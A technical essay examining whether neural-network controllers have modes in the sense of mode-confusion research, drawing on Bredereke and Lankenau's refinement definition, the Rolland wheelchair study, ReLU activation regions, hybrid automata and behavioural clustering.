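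Under the weaker relation, every machine refines a mental model that allows all events and all refusals, so a person who expects nothing in particular from a drone can never suffer a mode confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise that keeping track of many open possibilities can overload a person, but they treat this as a separate kind of error. Finding no mode confusion in a neural policy would therefore mean little unless the mental model made definite predictions.

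### A divergence that shows up late

In the same apparatus, a state is a potential future behaviour, which is a set of failures describing everything the system might do or refuse to do from now on. Two states therefore differ only if the system may behave differently later.

Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate the idea with a small machine that has two inputs, *a* and *b*. The user thinks it has three states. In state 1, input *a* gives output *x* and leads to state 2. In state 2, both inputs give *y* and lead to state 3. In state 3, input *a* gives *z* and leads back to state 1. The real machine is the same except that input *b* in state 2 leads to a fourth state, where *a* also gives *z* but does not lead back to state 1.

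If the user enters *a*, *a*, *a*, *a*, the machine gives *x*, *y*, *z*, *x*, as expected. The sequence *a*, *b*, *a*, *a* goes differently:

| Input | Machine's output | Output the user expects | Same potential future afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *x* | *x* | yes |
| *b* | *y* | *y* | no |
| *a* | *z* | *z* | no |
| *a* | *z* | *x* | no |

The user's model diverges from the real machine at the second input, but he doesn't notice until the fourth because every output in between is what he expects. The future behaviour already differs after the second input, because two more presses of *a* give *z*, *z* on the real machine, while the user's model predicts *z*, *x*. An observer who has seen enough runs could establish this without opening the machine. The captain in the altitude-capture incident had a similar delay between turning the wheel and passing 5,000 feet.

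### The senses and the safety abstraction

The definition has two further elements, the first of which is the user's senses. A person reacts to what he perceives, so the definition must compare what he perceives of the machine with what he expects to perceive. Bredereke and Lankenau write REQ for the behaviour of the machine and its environment, SENSE for the user's senses, and a superscript M for the user's mental model of either. An automation surprise occurs if and only if SENSE(REQ) does not refine SENSE<sup>M</sup>(REQ<sup>M</sup>). SENSE<sup>M</sup> includes what people know about their own limits, so a driver who remembers that he can't see behind him is less easily surprised by what happens there.

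The second element is an abstraction that keeps only what matters for safety. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002), an earlier version of the work, gives examples from a robotic wheelchair. A wheelchair about to turn its wheels to 30 degrees is in a different state from one about to turn them to 35 degrees, but the difference does not affect whether it avoids an obstacle. Similarly, all speeds above 80 centimetres per second become "fast". A mode is a potential future behaviour of the system after this abstraction. A mode confusion occurs if and only if the abstracted machine, as the user perceives it, does not refine the abstracted mental model.

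Formally, then, a mode is the same kind of thing as a state, and only the abstraction distinguishes them. This removes the usual distinction between mode confusion and other automation surprises. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that if behaviour differs from what the user expected, there must be two different modes, so every surprise that remains after the abstraction is a mode confusion. The sceptic's point was that a network without mode transitions could surprise people only by how it behaves. That point loses its force under this definition, partly because the definition widens the term "mode".

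### What the wheelchair analysis found

The wheelchair, Rolland, is a commercial power wheelchair to which researchers in Bremen added a computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The user drives with a joystick. When an obstacle is in the way, the software steers round it on the side where the joystick is pointing. If the joystick points straight at the obstacle, the chair approaches it. After a detour, the software steers back to the original heading, because a user who hasn't noticed the detour will probably keep the joystick where it was.

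Bredereke and Lankenau had no requirements document for Rolland, so they reconstructed one from the source code. Lankenau, who had driven the chair extensively and could write CSP, supplied the mental model. He wrote it down before they returned to the code, so that a fresh memory of the program would not influence it. The model had four parts: halting, driving under the user's control, avoiding an obstacle, and steering back. The comparison worked even though the software was structured differently, as an endless loop that reads the sensors, chooses a routine and sets the motors. The software did, however, contain an "avoid" routine and a "steer-back" routine.

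The detailed models were far too large for FDR to compare. The abstract versions reduced speed commands between −42 and 84 centimetres per second to standstill, slow or fast, and reduced the map of obstacles to the nearest obstacle on the current path. A single check then involved about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions.

The study found three mode confusions:

- **Obstacles out of sight.** In a curve, the back of the chair swings outwards and can come close to something behind the user's head. In one trace from FDR, the user sees an obstacle at a harmless distance and the chair suddenly stops because of a nearer one that he can't see. He thinks that he is in control, but the chair is avoiding an obstacle. The researchers had already noticed this problem when they wrote down what the user can perceive.
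- **Steering at a standstill.** Lankenau believed that the wheels return to straight whenever the chair stops. In fact the user can turn them while it stands still. Someone who doesn't know this may start moving before the wheels have turned far enough, and fail to get round an obstacle.
- **Slow senses.** The user can push the joystick forward and then to the right before he feels the first acceleration. The researchers did not consider this serious at the speed of a wheelchair.

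FDR found the second and third problems, which were new to both researchers even though Lankenau knew the chair's more obscure properties. That is good evidence for the search. The final result is that no further mode confusions exist, but the researchers say the proof holds only for this user and only while his mental model stays the same. A novice might be confused by much else. The result also came after they corrected Lankenau's beliefs about the steering and his own field of view, and it relies on the chair reacting slowly enough for his senses to keep up.

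### How many modes a neural policy has

The definition comes from work on conventional software, but it doesn't depend on how a controller was made. When a neural network with fixed weights drives a car, the car and its surroundings can perform some sequences of events and not others, and after each sequence the car may refuse some events. The car therefore has potential future behaviours, so by this definition it has modes. How many it has and whether anyone could use them are still open questions.

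If an analyst records everything exactly, almost every state is a mode of its own. A car one centimetre further to the left steers slightly differently, and its path differs from then on. Bredereke and Lankenau cite a similar argument by Gavin Doherty about interactive systems in general. Almost any two states respond differently to some sequence of inputs, so a useful notion of mode has to begin with an abstraction relevant to the user.

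Replying to Chambers on the system-safety mailing list, Steve Tockey compared two senses of "state" using the example of a bank account. To a mathematician, accounts with 400.00 and 400.01 euros are in different states. An engineer may need only two states, Normal and Overdrawn, each an abstraction that groups balances that get the same responses. But the responses are the same only for some requests. If the overdraft limit is 200 euros, an account with 400 euros ignores a request for 1,000, and an account with 4,000 pays it, so two accounts in the Normal state can have different potential futures.

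Recording less detail may still leave many more than two modes. Suppose the analyst considers only withdrawals of one euro and notes whether each succeeds. Under Tockey's rules, an account with 400 euros allows 401 withdrawals and then refuses, and an account with 4,000 allows 4,001. Every whole number of euros is still a separate mode, although there are only two outcomes to record. To end up with two modes, the analyst must also stop counting and write that a withdrawal from a Normal account leaves it either Normal or Overdrawn. The model then doesn't specify which.

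A learned driving policy presents the same problem. Suppose it sometimes brakes for an obstacle in its lane and sometimes drives round it, and the analyst records only braking, stopping and crossing the lane line. On an otherwise empty road there may be just two possible futures, and therefore two modes, even if the boundary between the speeds and distances that lead to each is irregular. But if another car can pull out at any moment, two situations that shared a future may differ in how the policy responds to that car, just as the difference in the *a*, *b*, *a*, *a* sequence appeared two inputs later. Each additional event that could happen around the car can split the modes further.

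Whether a neural policy has four modes or millions thus depends on both the policy and the analyst's choices. For Rolland, the researchers knew what mattered for obstacle avoidance and had the code to consult when they decided that three speeds were enough. With a network, somebody has to measure whether it responds the same way to all "fast" speeds near an obstacle. If it doesn't, the abstraction either hides a difference that people should know about or needs another category.

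The right abstraction also depends on the purpose. Bredereke dropped the safety abstraction when he turned to telephones, where it made no sense. He found 12 mode confusions in 8 of the 22 examples in a benchmark of telephone features that interfere with each other. Degani and colleagues describe a machine with five states that can reach state 5 by more than one route. A user who only has to get it to state 5 doesn't need to know about the routes, but one who has to get it there through state 3 needs to know whether a certain condition is true. A passenger and a remote safety operator could likewise need different modes for the same car. The same is true of autopilots, but they come with an official list of modes to start from.

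If a network has no memory, like the racing policy, and its observations include everything relevant, two vehicles in the same physical situation, with the same surroundings, have the same potential future. By contrast, if a pilot using the autopilot that Degani and colleagues studied dials in a new altitude while the aircraft is levelling off, the result depends on the altitude at which the levelling-off began, so the pilot has to know something about the past. A memoryless network's behaviour can depend on the past in the same way if other software keeps a history for it.

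### Events on the vehicle

Bredereke and Lankenau's definition presupposes agreement on which events are relevant. They consider this a safe assumption in their field, since pilots and cockpit designers do not argue about whether pressing a button is relevant to flying. The engineers who train a network, however, work with observations and motor commands. Nobody has expectations about individual motor commands, so if these were the events, there would be no mental model to compare them with.

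A defender can answer that events describe the vehicle rather than the network. Bredereke and Lankenau use events such as the wheelchair starting to move, or the distance to a wall ahead falling below 70 centimetres. They can then require, without mentioning any internal state, that a chair that has approached a wall and has not yet moved back must not move further forward. An engineer could similarly define a car as crossing a lane line when a wheel passes over the marking, and as braking when its deceleration exceeds a chosen value. Neither definition mentions the network, so both remain usable after retraining. They would also apply to a car with a human driver, so an analyst could ask whether a person's expectations fit the network or the human driver better.

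This is a good answer for events that happen, but refusals are harder. Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing expects an approaching car to brake, and at 50 metres it has not done so. It may have refused, or it may be about to brake. The failures model is untimed, and a recording that ends at 50 metres can't show which is true. The analyst can get round this by defining another event on the vehicle, which occurs when the car comes within 20 metres of the crossing without having braked. But someone has to choose the 20-metre threshold, and the pedestrian and the passenger might choose different ones.

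People must also be able to perceive the events. Bredereke and Lankenau want the senses to do little more than rename the safety-relevant events, because otherwise mode confusion is bound to occur. A passenger may feel light braking that a pedestrian cannot see. An analyst would then need a separate set of events for each person, or a braking threshold high enough for both to perceive.

Some expectations are difficult to express as events. The pedestrian may think that the car has noticed her, or that it is letting her cross. Braking is evidence for this, but the car could be braking for a junction behind her. A model that contains only the braking is easier to check, but it omits the distinction she would make between these two cases.

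### A machine without a requirements document

In Bredereke and Lankenau's formulas, REQ is a requirements document, and they assume that somebody built the machine according to it. Much of the literature examines such documents. Joshi and colleagues analysed a specification of a flight guidance system's mode logic. They started with nineteen known ways of entering its Roll mode and, with their tools, found two more that people familiar with the specification had overlooked. They note that this logic suits model checking because nearly all its variables are true-or-false values or short lists, and that the results would probably have been quite different with more numerical variables. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, report 23 transitions that violated determinism. They trace these to three ambiguities, by which they mean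 that two systems built to the same specification could behave differently.

A learned policy may have no document of this kind. The reward formula is a poor substitute because it does not specify which sequences of events may occur, and a trained network can still do things that score badly.

Rolland had no requirements document either, but it was still analysed. Failures refinement is a relation between two sets of behaviours, which exist whether or not anyone has written them down. REQ could therefore stand for everything the car does under the policy. This would have an advantage, since an analysis of a document misses every fault that makes the product depart from it. The definition applies to a neural policy without a document, but an analyst still needs some description to work with. For Rolland, that was the source code, which the CSP version followed closely. A network's weights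 contain nothing similar to translate. Recordings of the car can refute refinement, since one trace outside the mental model is enough, but they cannot prove it.

If the car crosses the lane line where its passenger expected it to brake, a requirements document could also help to decide whether the car malfunctioned or the passenger misunderstood it. Without one, the analyst knows only that the car did not do what the passenger expected. Bredereke and Lankenau's motto that the user must not be surprised suggests changing the car, but in their own case study they mostly corrected the user.

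When they did propose a change to the wheelchair, it relied on the machine's internal routines. They suggested a light that comes on while the "avoid" or "steer-back" routine is running, so that the user would know why the chair was not following the joystick. A programmer could add this light in a few lines, because the routines exist. A neural policy has no such routine to connect the light to, so an engineer would have to build a second program that predicts from the observations whether the car is about to brake or swerve. Whenever that program was wrong, the light would mislead the passenger about the mode.

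## The reply that a neural network divides into hybrid-automaton regions

An engineer may not need a second program to tell which mode a ReLU network controller is in. Each hidden unit is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. The engineer can record this on/off pattern exactly at every control step, and the pattern determines the rule the network uses to turn observations into commands. One could therefore answer the sceptic that a ReLU policy already has modes, one for each pattern, and that an analyst only has to write them out as a hybrid automaton. Most of the mathematics behind this answer comes from researchers who want to prove systems safe and do not study automation surprises.

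### One affine rule for each pattern

Applying ReLU amounts to multiplying an active unit's weighted sum by one and an inactive unit's by zero. For a given pattern, nothing nonlinear remains. A network with two hidden layers computes

*f*(*x*) = *W*<sub>3</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub>(*W*<sub>2</sub>*D*<sub>1</sub>(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + *b*<sub>2</sub>) + *b*<sub>3</sub>

where *x* is the list of observations, the *W*s contain the weights and the *b*s the constants. *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit in the layer and a 0 for every inactive one. As long as the pattern stays the same, so do these two matrices, and multiplying out the brackets leaves a single matrix and a single vector. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole network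 as a sum over its regions:

*f*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> 1<sub>*r*</sub>(*x*) (*W*<sub>*r*</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>*r*</sub>)

The factor 1<sub>*r*</sub>(*x*) is one if *x* lies in region *r* and zero otherwise, so only one term contributes for any observation. The formula is exact. The regions are polyhedra, with flat boundaries, because within a region every unit's weighted sum is an affine function of the observations.

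A network with one input and two units shows how a region can mean something:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x* − 1) − 1

When *x* is below −1, neither unit is active and the output is −1. Between −1 and 1, only the first unit is active and the output equals *x*. Above 1, both are active, their slopes cancel, and the output stays at 1. A control engineer would recognise this as a proportional controller with limits, and could name the regions "saturated low", "proportional" and "saturated high". The names would also help an operator predict that a larger error will bring a larger correction in the proportional region but not in the other two.

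Now add a third unit with a tiny weight, 0.001·ReLU(*x* − 0.5):

| Input | Output with two units | Output with three units |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 to 0.5 | *x* | *x* |
| 0.5 to 1 | *x* | 1.001*x* − 0.0005 |
| above 1 | 1 | 0.001*x* + 0.9995 |

The network now has four regions. For inputs between −3 and 3, its output has changed by at most 0.0025, too little for anyone watching the machine to notice.

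An engineer can even add a region without changing the network's output. If one new unit adds ReLU(*x* − 0.5) to the original network and another subtracts it, both units switch on at 0.5 and cancel. The new network gives the same output as the original for every input but has a different number of activation regions. A vehicle would behave identically with either network, so under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition the two must have the same modes. Activation regions therefore cannot be modes in that sense. Counting only regions whose affine rules differ would exclude the region added by the cancelling pair, but not the one added by the unit whose weight is 0.001.

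Activation regions also differ from an autopilot's modes in that the network's output does not jump at the boundary between them. The unit that switches there has a weighted sum of zero, so it contributes nothing at the boundary whether it is treated as on or off. The autopilot in the altitude-capture incident, however, went straight from levelling off to climbing when the captain turned the wheel. The regions do not overlap either, because the observations alone determine which region a network is in, whereas a thermostat at 20 degrees may be on or off. An engineer who already has the observations therefore learns nothing new from the region. Knowing the region could still help a person on the ground who can't read twenty numbers, if there were few regions and each went with a recognisable way of flying.

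That is possible, since control engineers design piecewise-affine controllers themselves. Cohan and colleagues mention gain scheduling, which uses different settings in different operating conditions. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from controllers that plan a short way ahead at every step. The resulting policy is piecewise affine, which makes a ReLU network a natural choice for approximating it. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves that a finite ReLU network can exactly represent any continuous piecewise-affine policy with finitely many regions. A network could therefore have the same regions that an engineer would have chosen, but the proof does not imply that training will find them.

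### How many regions there are

With two inputs, the boundary of each first-layer unit is a straight line in the plane. An undivided plane is one region, each line adds one, and each crossing of two lines adds one more. A single layer of *n* units therefore produces at most 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 regions. For 64 units, this is 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081.

The racing policy has twenty inputs, and the same kind of count for its first layer alone gives at most about 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> regions. The two later layers divide these further. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, note that a network with *N* units has 2<sup>*N*</sup> conceivable patterns, most of which can't occur, and that *N*<sup>*n*</sup> is a better estimate for *n* inputs. Taken literally, this estimate gives about 5 × 10<sup>45</sup> regions for the racing policy's 192 units. Dividing each input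 into ten intervals gave only 10<sup>20</sup> cells, which was already far too many to search.

A single flight visits very few of these regions. A policy that sends 500 commands a second makes 30,000 decisions a minute, so it can visit at most 30,000 regions in that time. But a list of the regions visited in one flight describes only that flight, and the next flight may visit others.

Vincent and Schwager list every region in a chosen part of the input space by starting in one polyhedron and working out which of its faces are real boundaries. They then switch the units that change at each boundary, which gives the pattern of the neighbouring polyhedron, and repeat until they find no new neighbours. The procedure resembles Murphi's search through the states of an autopilot, except that it moves to regions adjacent in space rather than to states that come next in time. Networks with only a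 few hundred units can have between 100,000 and a million regions in the part examined.

### From patterns to a hybrid automaton

In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) fully translate a neural network into a hybrid automaton. Each activation pattern that occurs becomes a mode. The polyhedron of inputs that produce this pattern becomes the mode's invariant, and the affine rule becomes its flow condition. Two modes have a transition between them if their polyhedra share a face and the motion crosses it. In practice, their program adds a transition whenever two polyhedra share a corner, which is faster but may include transitions that never happen. The guard, the condition for making a transition, is the invariant of the mode being entered.

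The program avoids testing every pattern by taking the units one at a time. If a unit's boundary does not cut the polyhedron found so far, the unit can have only one value there, and the program drops the other branch and all the patterns that follow from it.

The network in this work, however, approximates the equations of motion of a system such as a jet engine or a steam governor, rather than controlling it. Its input is the system's state, and its output is the rate at which that state changes. Abate and colleagues train the network on sample points, then use a solver to search for a point where the error exceeds a set bound. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and resume training. Once the solver finds none, they add the permitted error to the automaton as a disturbance, so that the automaton covers everything the original system can do.

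Because the network is a stand-in for something else, its designers could keep it small. Engineers usually turn nonlinear equations into a hybrid automaton by dividing the state space into a grid, which can produce more modes than verification tools can handle. According to Abate and colleagues, these tools were made for models that rarely have more than a hundred discrete states. The networks Abate and colleagues built have 10 to 28 hidden units, and the resulting automata have 6 to 32 modes. Engineers choose the size of a flight policy so that it flies well, and it may have far more regions than any such tool can handle.

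In these small examples, the number of modes depends on more than the number of units. Twelve units gave 6 modes for a water tank and 29 for a steam governor, while 26 units gave only 8 for a jet engine. This is partly because the systems have different numbers of variables, and the same number of boundaries can cut a higher-dimensional space into more pieces.

For a controller, the translation would take further work. A policy's affine rule gives only the command, so the analyst has to substitute it into the vehicle's equations of motion. The result is affine only if those equations are, and a drone's are not. The timing also differs, because a network controller updates its command only at discrete steps. A drone that crosses a region boundary just after one step keeps following the old command until the next step.

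### An automaton whose modes are layers

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, turned networks with smooth activation functions into hybrid automata as well. They relied on a property of the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), whose slope at any point is σ(*x*)(1 − σ(*x*)). For a fixed *x*, they defined *g*(*t*) = σ(*tx*), where *t* is an artificial clock that runs from 0 to 1. This quantity starts at 0.5, changes according to

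d*g*/d*t* = *x* *g*(1 − *g*)

and reaches σ(*x*) when the clock reaches 1. A tool that follows continuous motion can therefore compute a sigmoid by letting *g* run for one unit of artificial time. All the units in a layer run at once in this way, and together they make up one mode. When the clock reaches 1, the automaton uses the results to set up the next layer, resets the clock and moves to the next mode.

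A network with *L* layers becomes an automaton with *L* + 1 modes, which are stages of a calculation. They always occur in the same order, and the guards depend only on the clock. Ivanov and colleagues applied the method to Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to drive up the hill on its left to gather momentum for the one on its right. An observer would see two phases in the car's motion, but neither is a mode of the network's automaton, which runs through all its modes at every control step whichever way the car is going. The combined model of car and network does have some modes that concern the motion, which come from the limits on the car's speed and position.

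The translation served its purpose of verification. The researchers used a tool called Flow\* to prove that the car would get up the hill with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. They then found that a start at −0.6 earned only 88. They could treat tanh networks, such as the two fastest in MonoRace, in almost the same way. But an analyst looking for modes to compare with a mental model would gain nothing from such an automaton. Being able to write a network as a hybrid automaton is therefore weak evidence that it has modes in any sense that matters to an operator.

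### What training does to the regions

The modes that Abate and colleagues obtain from activation patterns at least correspond to different regions of the state space. If such regions serve as a controller's modes, one would expect training to fit them to the task. Cohan and colleagues investigated this in 2022, suspecting that regions would become smaller and denser where a robot spends most of its time, because smaller regions allow finer control.

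They trained policies for four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer). They used 18 network architectures with 32 to 192 units and trained each with five random seeds. One of the largest architectures has three layers of 64 units, the same as the racing policy. To measure density, they traced a robot's path through the network's input space, counted every boundary on the straight lines between successive observations, and divided by the path's length and the number of units. They used a path recorded from the finished policy so that they could compare earlier stages of training on the same path.

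The number of boundaries on this path rose by only about 50 percent during training. The boundary density per unit agreed to within about 30 percent across all the architectures on HalfCheetah and was slightly higher for deeper networks, so a network with twice as many units has roughly twice as many boundaries along a path of the same length. The density along the paths of robots that moved at random was in the same range as along the trained robot's path.

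The density showed the same gradual rise in LunarLander, a landing task without a repeating gait. With a different training algorithm, it behaved differently at first but followed much the same course later in training.

Another experiment supports the argument about networks with the same output. Cohan and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train new networks to copy the finished HalfCheetah policies from recordings. The copies had the same architectures and achieved similar rewards, but crossed far fewer regions. The researchers suggest that training history or initial weights could explain the difference. The copies' paths were also shorter, so they did not move exactly as the originals did, but the number of regions evidently depends on much besides how well the robot runs.

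The regions are real, but their number depends more on the size of the network than on the structure of the task. Suppose an engineer trains one policy with 64 units and another with 128, and both make the cheetah run equally well along similar paths. The larger network's trajectory will cross about twice as many region boundaries in each stride. Treating regions as modes would therefore make the second robot seem twice as hard to understand, even though a spectator could use the same mental model for both.

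*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) gives similar evidence from networks that are not controllers, reporting reduced use of affine regions as tasks become more complex.

A single region can also cover several behaviours. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites work in which linear policies solved tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for walking robots. A linear policy applies the same rule everywhere, so it has only one region. If it makes a robot walk, the robot still swings one leg and then the other, but these changes come from the body and the ground rather than from a change in the policy's rule. The number of regions is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of behaviours a person might want to tell apart.

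The HalfCheetah results still allow a more favourable reading. The researchers computed only the average density along each path, so regions could still bunch together at important moments, such as when a foot touches the ground. They list the distribution of densities as future work. The robot also returned to some of the same regions as its gait repeated, so the order of the regions might indicate where it is in its stride. A plain count also weights every boundary equally, including ones like the boundary at 0.5 in the three-unit example.

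### Merging the regions

One remedy is to merge neighbouring regions whose rules are nearly the same. In the three-unit example, an analyst who tolerates an error of 0.01 can use the rule *x* for all inputs between −1 and 1. Over inputs from −3 to 3, no single affine rule fits both the proportional region and a saturated region within that error, so merging leaves the three meaningful regions. Rushby and colleagues similarly combined the autopilot's "capture armed" and ALT CAP states into one to match the pilot's mental model.

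The difficulty for a network is choosing what the merged regions should have in common. An aircraft taxiing example from Vincent and Schwager shows how much this choice matters. A network steers the aircraft towards the centreline of a runway, using images from a camera on the wing. Vincent and Schwager combined it with a network that imitates the camera and another that imitates the aircraft's motion. This made the closed loop a single ReLU network with two inputs, the distance from the centreline and the heading. This combined network has 93,298 regions, which their program took 44 hours to list.

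Yet in the area Vincent and Schwager examined, up to 5 metres from the centreline and 15 degrees off the heading, the aircraft has only two stable fixed points, meaning states to which it returns after a small disturbance. Two categories are therefore enough for someone who only needs to know where the aircraft will end up. The exact boundaries of those categories are complicated, however. Vincent and Schwager calculated which starting states lead to each fixed point, working backwards for 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing. They merged polyhedra at every step and still needed 13,805 of them to describe the two sets. The result applies to the combined network, and a real aircraft could behave differently from the networks that imitate it.

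*Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) also treats the closed loop as one piecewise-linear function. It uses this form to construct stability proofs for systems with a single resting point. Merging the regions of such a system by destination would leave only one category.

Merging regions by destination gives a different result from merging them by steering rule. Regions with quite different rules may lead to the same fixed point, and two aircraft with almost the same rule may drift apart if they start near the line between states that lead to different fixed points. A small error in the command may therefore cause a large error in the prediction.

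Predicting further ahead can also require more regions. For a learned model of an oscillator, Vincent and Schwager found 248 regions when the network computed one step of motion and 33,946 when it computed ten steps at once. Two states that share a rule now may be in different regions a few steps later. Anyone who defines a mode by future behaviour, as Bredereke and Lankenau do, may have to split some activation regions as well as merge others.

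Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) obtain much shorter lists in *ORCAID*. Their program runs a trained policy, groups the states it visits, adds some random variation to them and records the policy's action in each resulting state. It then cuts the state space with flat boundaries and fits an affine rule to the actions on each side. Finally, it merges neighbouring regions if one rule fits both well enough, for example if merging raises the error in each by less than 5 percent.

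For Mountain Car, two rules performed as well as the original network. With position *x* and velocity *v* scaled to run from 0 to 1, the rules are

0.8*x* + 0.4 and 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9

The first is always positive and the second always negative, so one rule pushes the car to the right and the other to the left. These rules are much closer to being usable by a spectator than the layers in Verisig's automaton. The researchers also fitted a coarse model with only two regions to Swimmer, a simulated chain of segments that propels itself by bending. They interpret one region as the power stroke, which produces thrust, and the other as the recovery stroke.

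Merged rules may also help with repairs, which are difficult when no single rule in a network is responsible for a surprise. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from their models, reflected the regions where the rules applied, and had the rules override the network in the reflected regions. For Swimmer, this led to an improvement in 61 percent of cases, of at most 4.2 percent, probably because the network had not fully learned that the swimmer is symmetrical. An engineer would at least know when the override applies and what it does.

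The rules are still an approximation, and the researchers warn that small deviations can add up until the robot follows a different path. They tested nine tasks with at most 17 state variables, so it is unknown how well the method would work on a twenty-input racing policy or on camera images. They had six language models judge how understandable the rules were and left a survey of people for later work, so it is still untested whether a person who had learned the two Mountain Car rules would predict the car better.

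ORCAID is good evidence that some trained policies have a short description with regions that people can name. It is weaker evidence that activation regions are modes, because the program uses only the policy's outputs in sampled situations and never examines the network's units. It could be applied just as well to a tanh network, which has no activation regions.

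## The reply that modes can be recovered by clustering behaviour

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found a swimming robot's power stroke and recovery stroke by looking only at what its policy did in sampled situations. An analyst can go further by doing without control rules and sorting recordings of the machine into groups by similarity. If the groups are few and clearly separate, they may be modes that nobody wrote into the network. This often works without access to the network's weights. But most clustering algorithms return clusters even for data without divisions, so a cluster needs further support before it counts as a mode.

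### From recordings to clusters

The simplest behaviour to cluster is the trajectory, the list of states that a vehicle or robot passes through in one run. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) clusters whole trajectories of simulated machines. Because two runs rarely have the same length, it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches the recordings to match as closely as possible and then adds up the remaining differences to get a distance. Suppose one car records speeds of 10, 5 and 0 metres per second, and another records 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 0. The distance between them is zero, because one value in the first recording can pair with several in the second. Yet the second car brakes later, which would matter to a pedestrian.

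Hierarchical clustering then starts with every trajectory in its own cluster. It merges the two closest clusters, notes the distance between them, and repeats this until one cluster is left. The analyst chooses a cut-off distance and undoes every merge above it. He et al. set the cut-off at 10, 20 or 30 percent of the largest merge distance.

For example, suppose five cars stop 1, 2, 10, 11 and 50 metres before a crossing, and the distance between two clusters is the gap between their nearest members. The merges happen at distances of 1, 1, 8 and 39. A cut at 10 or 20 percent of the largest merge distance leaves three clusters, and a cut at 30 percent leaves two. If the last car had stopped 500 metres away, the largest merge distance would be 489 and even the 10 percent cut would put the other four cars in one cluster, so one unusual run can change how the algorithm groups all the others.

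An analyst with access to the network can cluster its latent activations, which are the outputs of its hidden units. In a layer of 64 units, each moment of a run is a point in a 64-dimensional space. The analyst groups nearby points and records which group follows which to build a graph of states. In 2016, Tom Zahavy and colleagues built such graphs for deep Q-networks playing Atari games. These networks estimate the value of each available action. But activations can differ when behaviour does not, as with the pair of units that cancel each other, so the analyst still has to compare the clusters with what the machine does.

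A second network can also learn the groups. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), whose latent codes belong to the analyst's network and not to the controller. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder turns the states and actions recorded so far into a list of 128 numbers.
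2. The program replaces this list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which has 16 or 128 entries depending on the task.
3. A decoder tries to predict the following states from the codes, and training reduces its error.

The codes are too fine-grained to serve as behaviours, so Rishav and colleagues join them into a graph. The connection from code *c*<sub>*i*</sub> to code *c*<sub>*j*</sub> has the weight

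*w*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Count(*c*<sub>*i*</sub> → *c*<sub>*j*</sub>) + λ‖*c*<sub>*i*</sub> − *c*<sub>*j*</sub>‖²

where Count is the normalised frequency with which one code follows the other. The researchers added the second term to keep similar codes together. As printed, it does the opposite, because codes that lie further apart get a larger weight, and the next step treats a larger weight as greater similarity. The formula may simply contain a misprint.

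Spectral clustering then divides the graph where its connections are weak. It adds the weights in both directions to get a matrix *S*, and computes the eigenvalues of *D* − *S*, where *D* is the diagonal matrix of *S*'s row sums. A graph made of three unconnected pieces has exactly three zero eigenvalues. If the pieces are almost unconnected, three eigenvalues are close to zero and the fourth is noticeably larger. The program finds the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues and uses the number of eigenvalues below it as the number of clusters.

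An analyst can also extract a finite-state machine, like Rushby's model of the autopilot, from a recurrent policy, which keeps a list of numbers in memory from one step to the next. She records the memory and the observations at every step and rounds both to a small set of values. She then notes which memory value follows each combination of memory and observation, and merges memory values that always lead to the same actions and the same successors. Researchers have extracted such machines from recurrent policies that play simple video games. The analyst can run the machine in place of the network to see whether it controls as well. Of all these groupings, a state of memory is the closest to `pitch_mode`, since it can differ while everything outside the controller is the same. The racing network keeps no memory, so it has no such machine to extract.

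### Coloured maps

Researchers often present clusters of activations as coloured groups of points on a two-dimensional plot. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which an algorithm such as t-SNE or UMAP places the high-dimensional points on a plane and the analyst colours them by known labels or by the output of a clustering algorithm. Such a plot is not strong evidence for separate modes, even when the groups look distinct.

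Both algorithms pull neighbouring points together and push others apart, which can create gaps that the data do not have. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which t-SNE draws two distinct clusters from points that are all nearly the same distance apart. t-SNE can also hide clusters. In another example, the data form two obvious clusters except for one deliberately placed point, and the map shows a shapeless blob. UMAP is also partly random, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that two runs with identical settings can give different pictures of the same data, with visual artefacts.

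*Cluster and then Embed* also cites proofs that t-SNE keeps well-separated clusters apart under certain conditions. These proofs assume that the clusters exist, so they don't show that the islands an analyst sees on a map are real clusters.

Colouring a map of activations by label is a separate problem, because the labels can be discrete even when the behaviour is continuous. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to represent actions from video alone, using a representation designed to be continuous. One of its UMAP maps shows these representations for a survival game, coloured by the key that produced each movement. If points of one colour lie together, the representation carries information about the keys, but the colours are discrete because the keyboard has separate keys. Similarly, an analyst who colours a drone's activations by "climbing" and "descending" will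 get two colours even if the vertical speed varies smoothly through zero.

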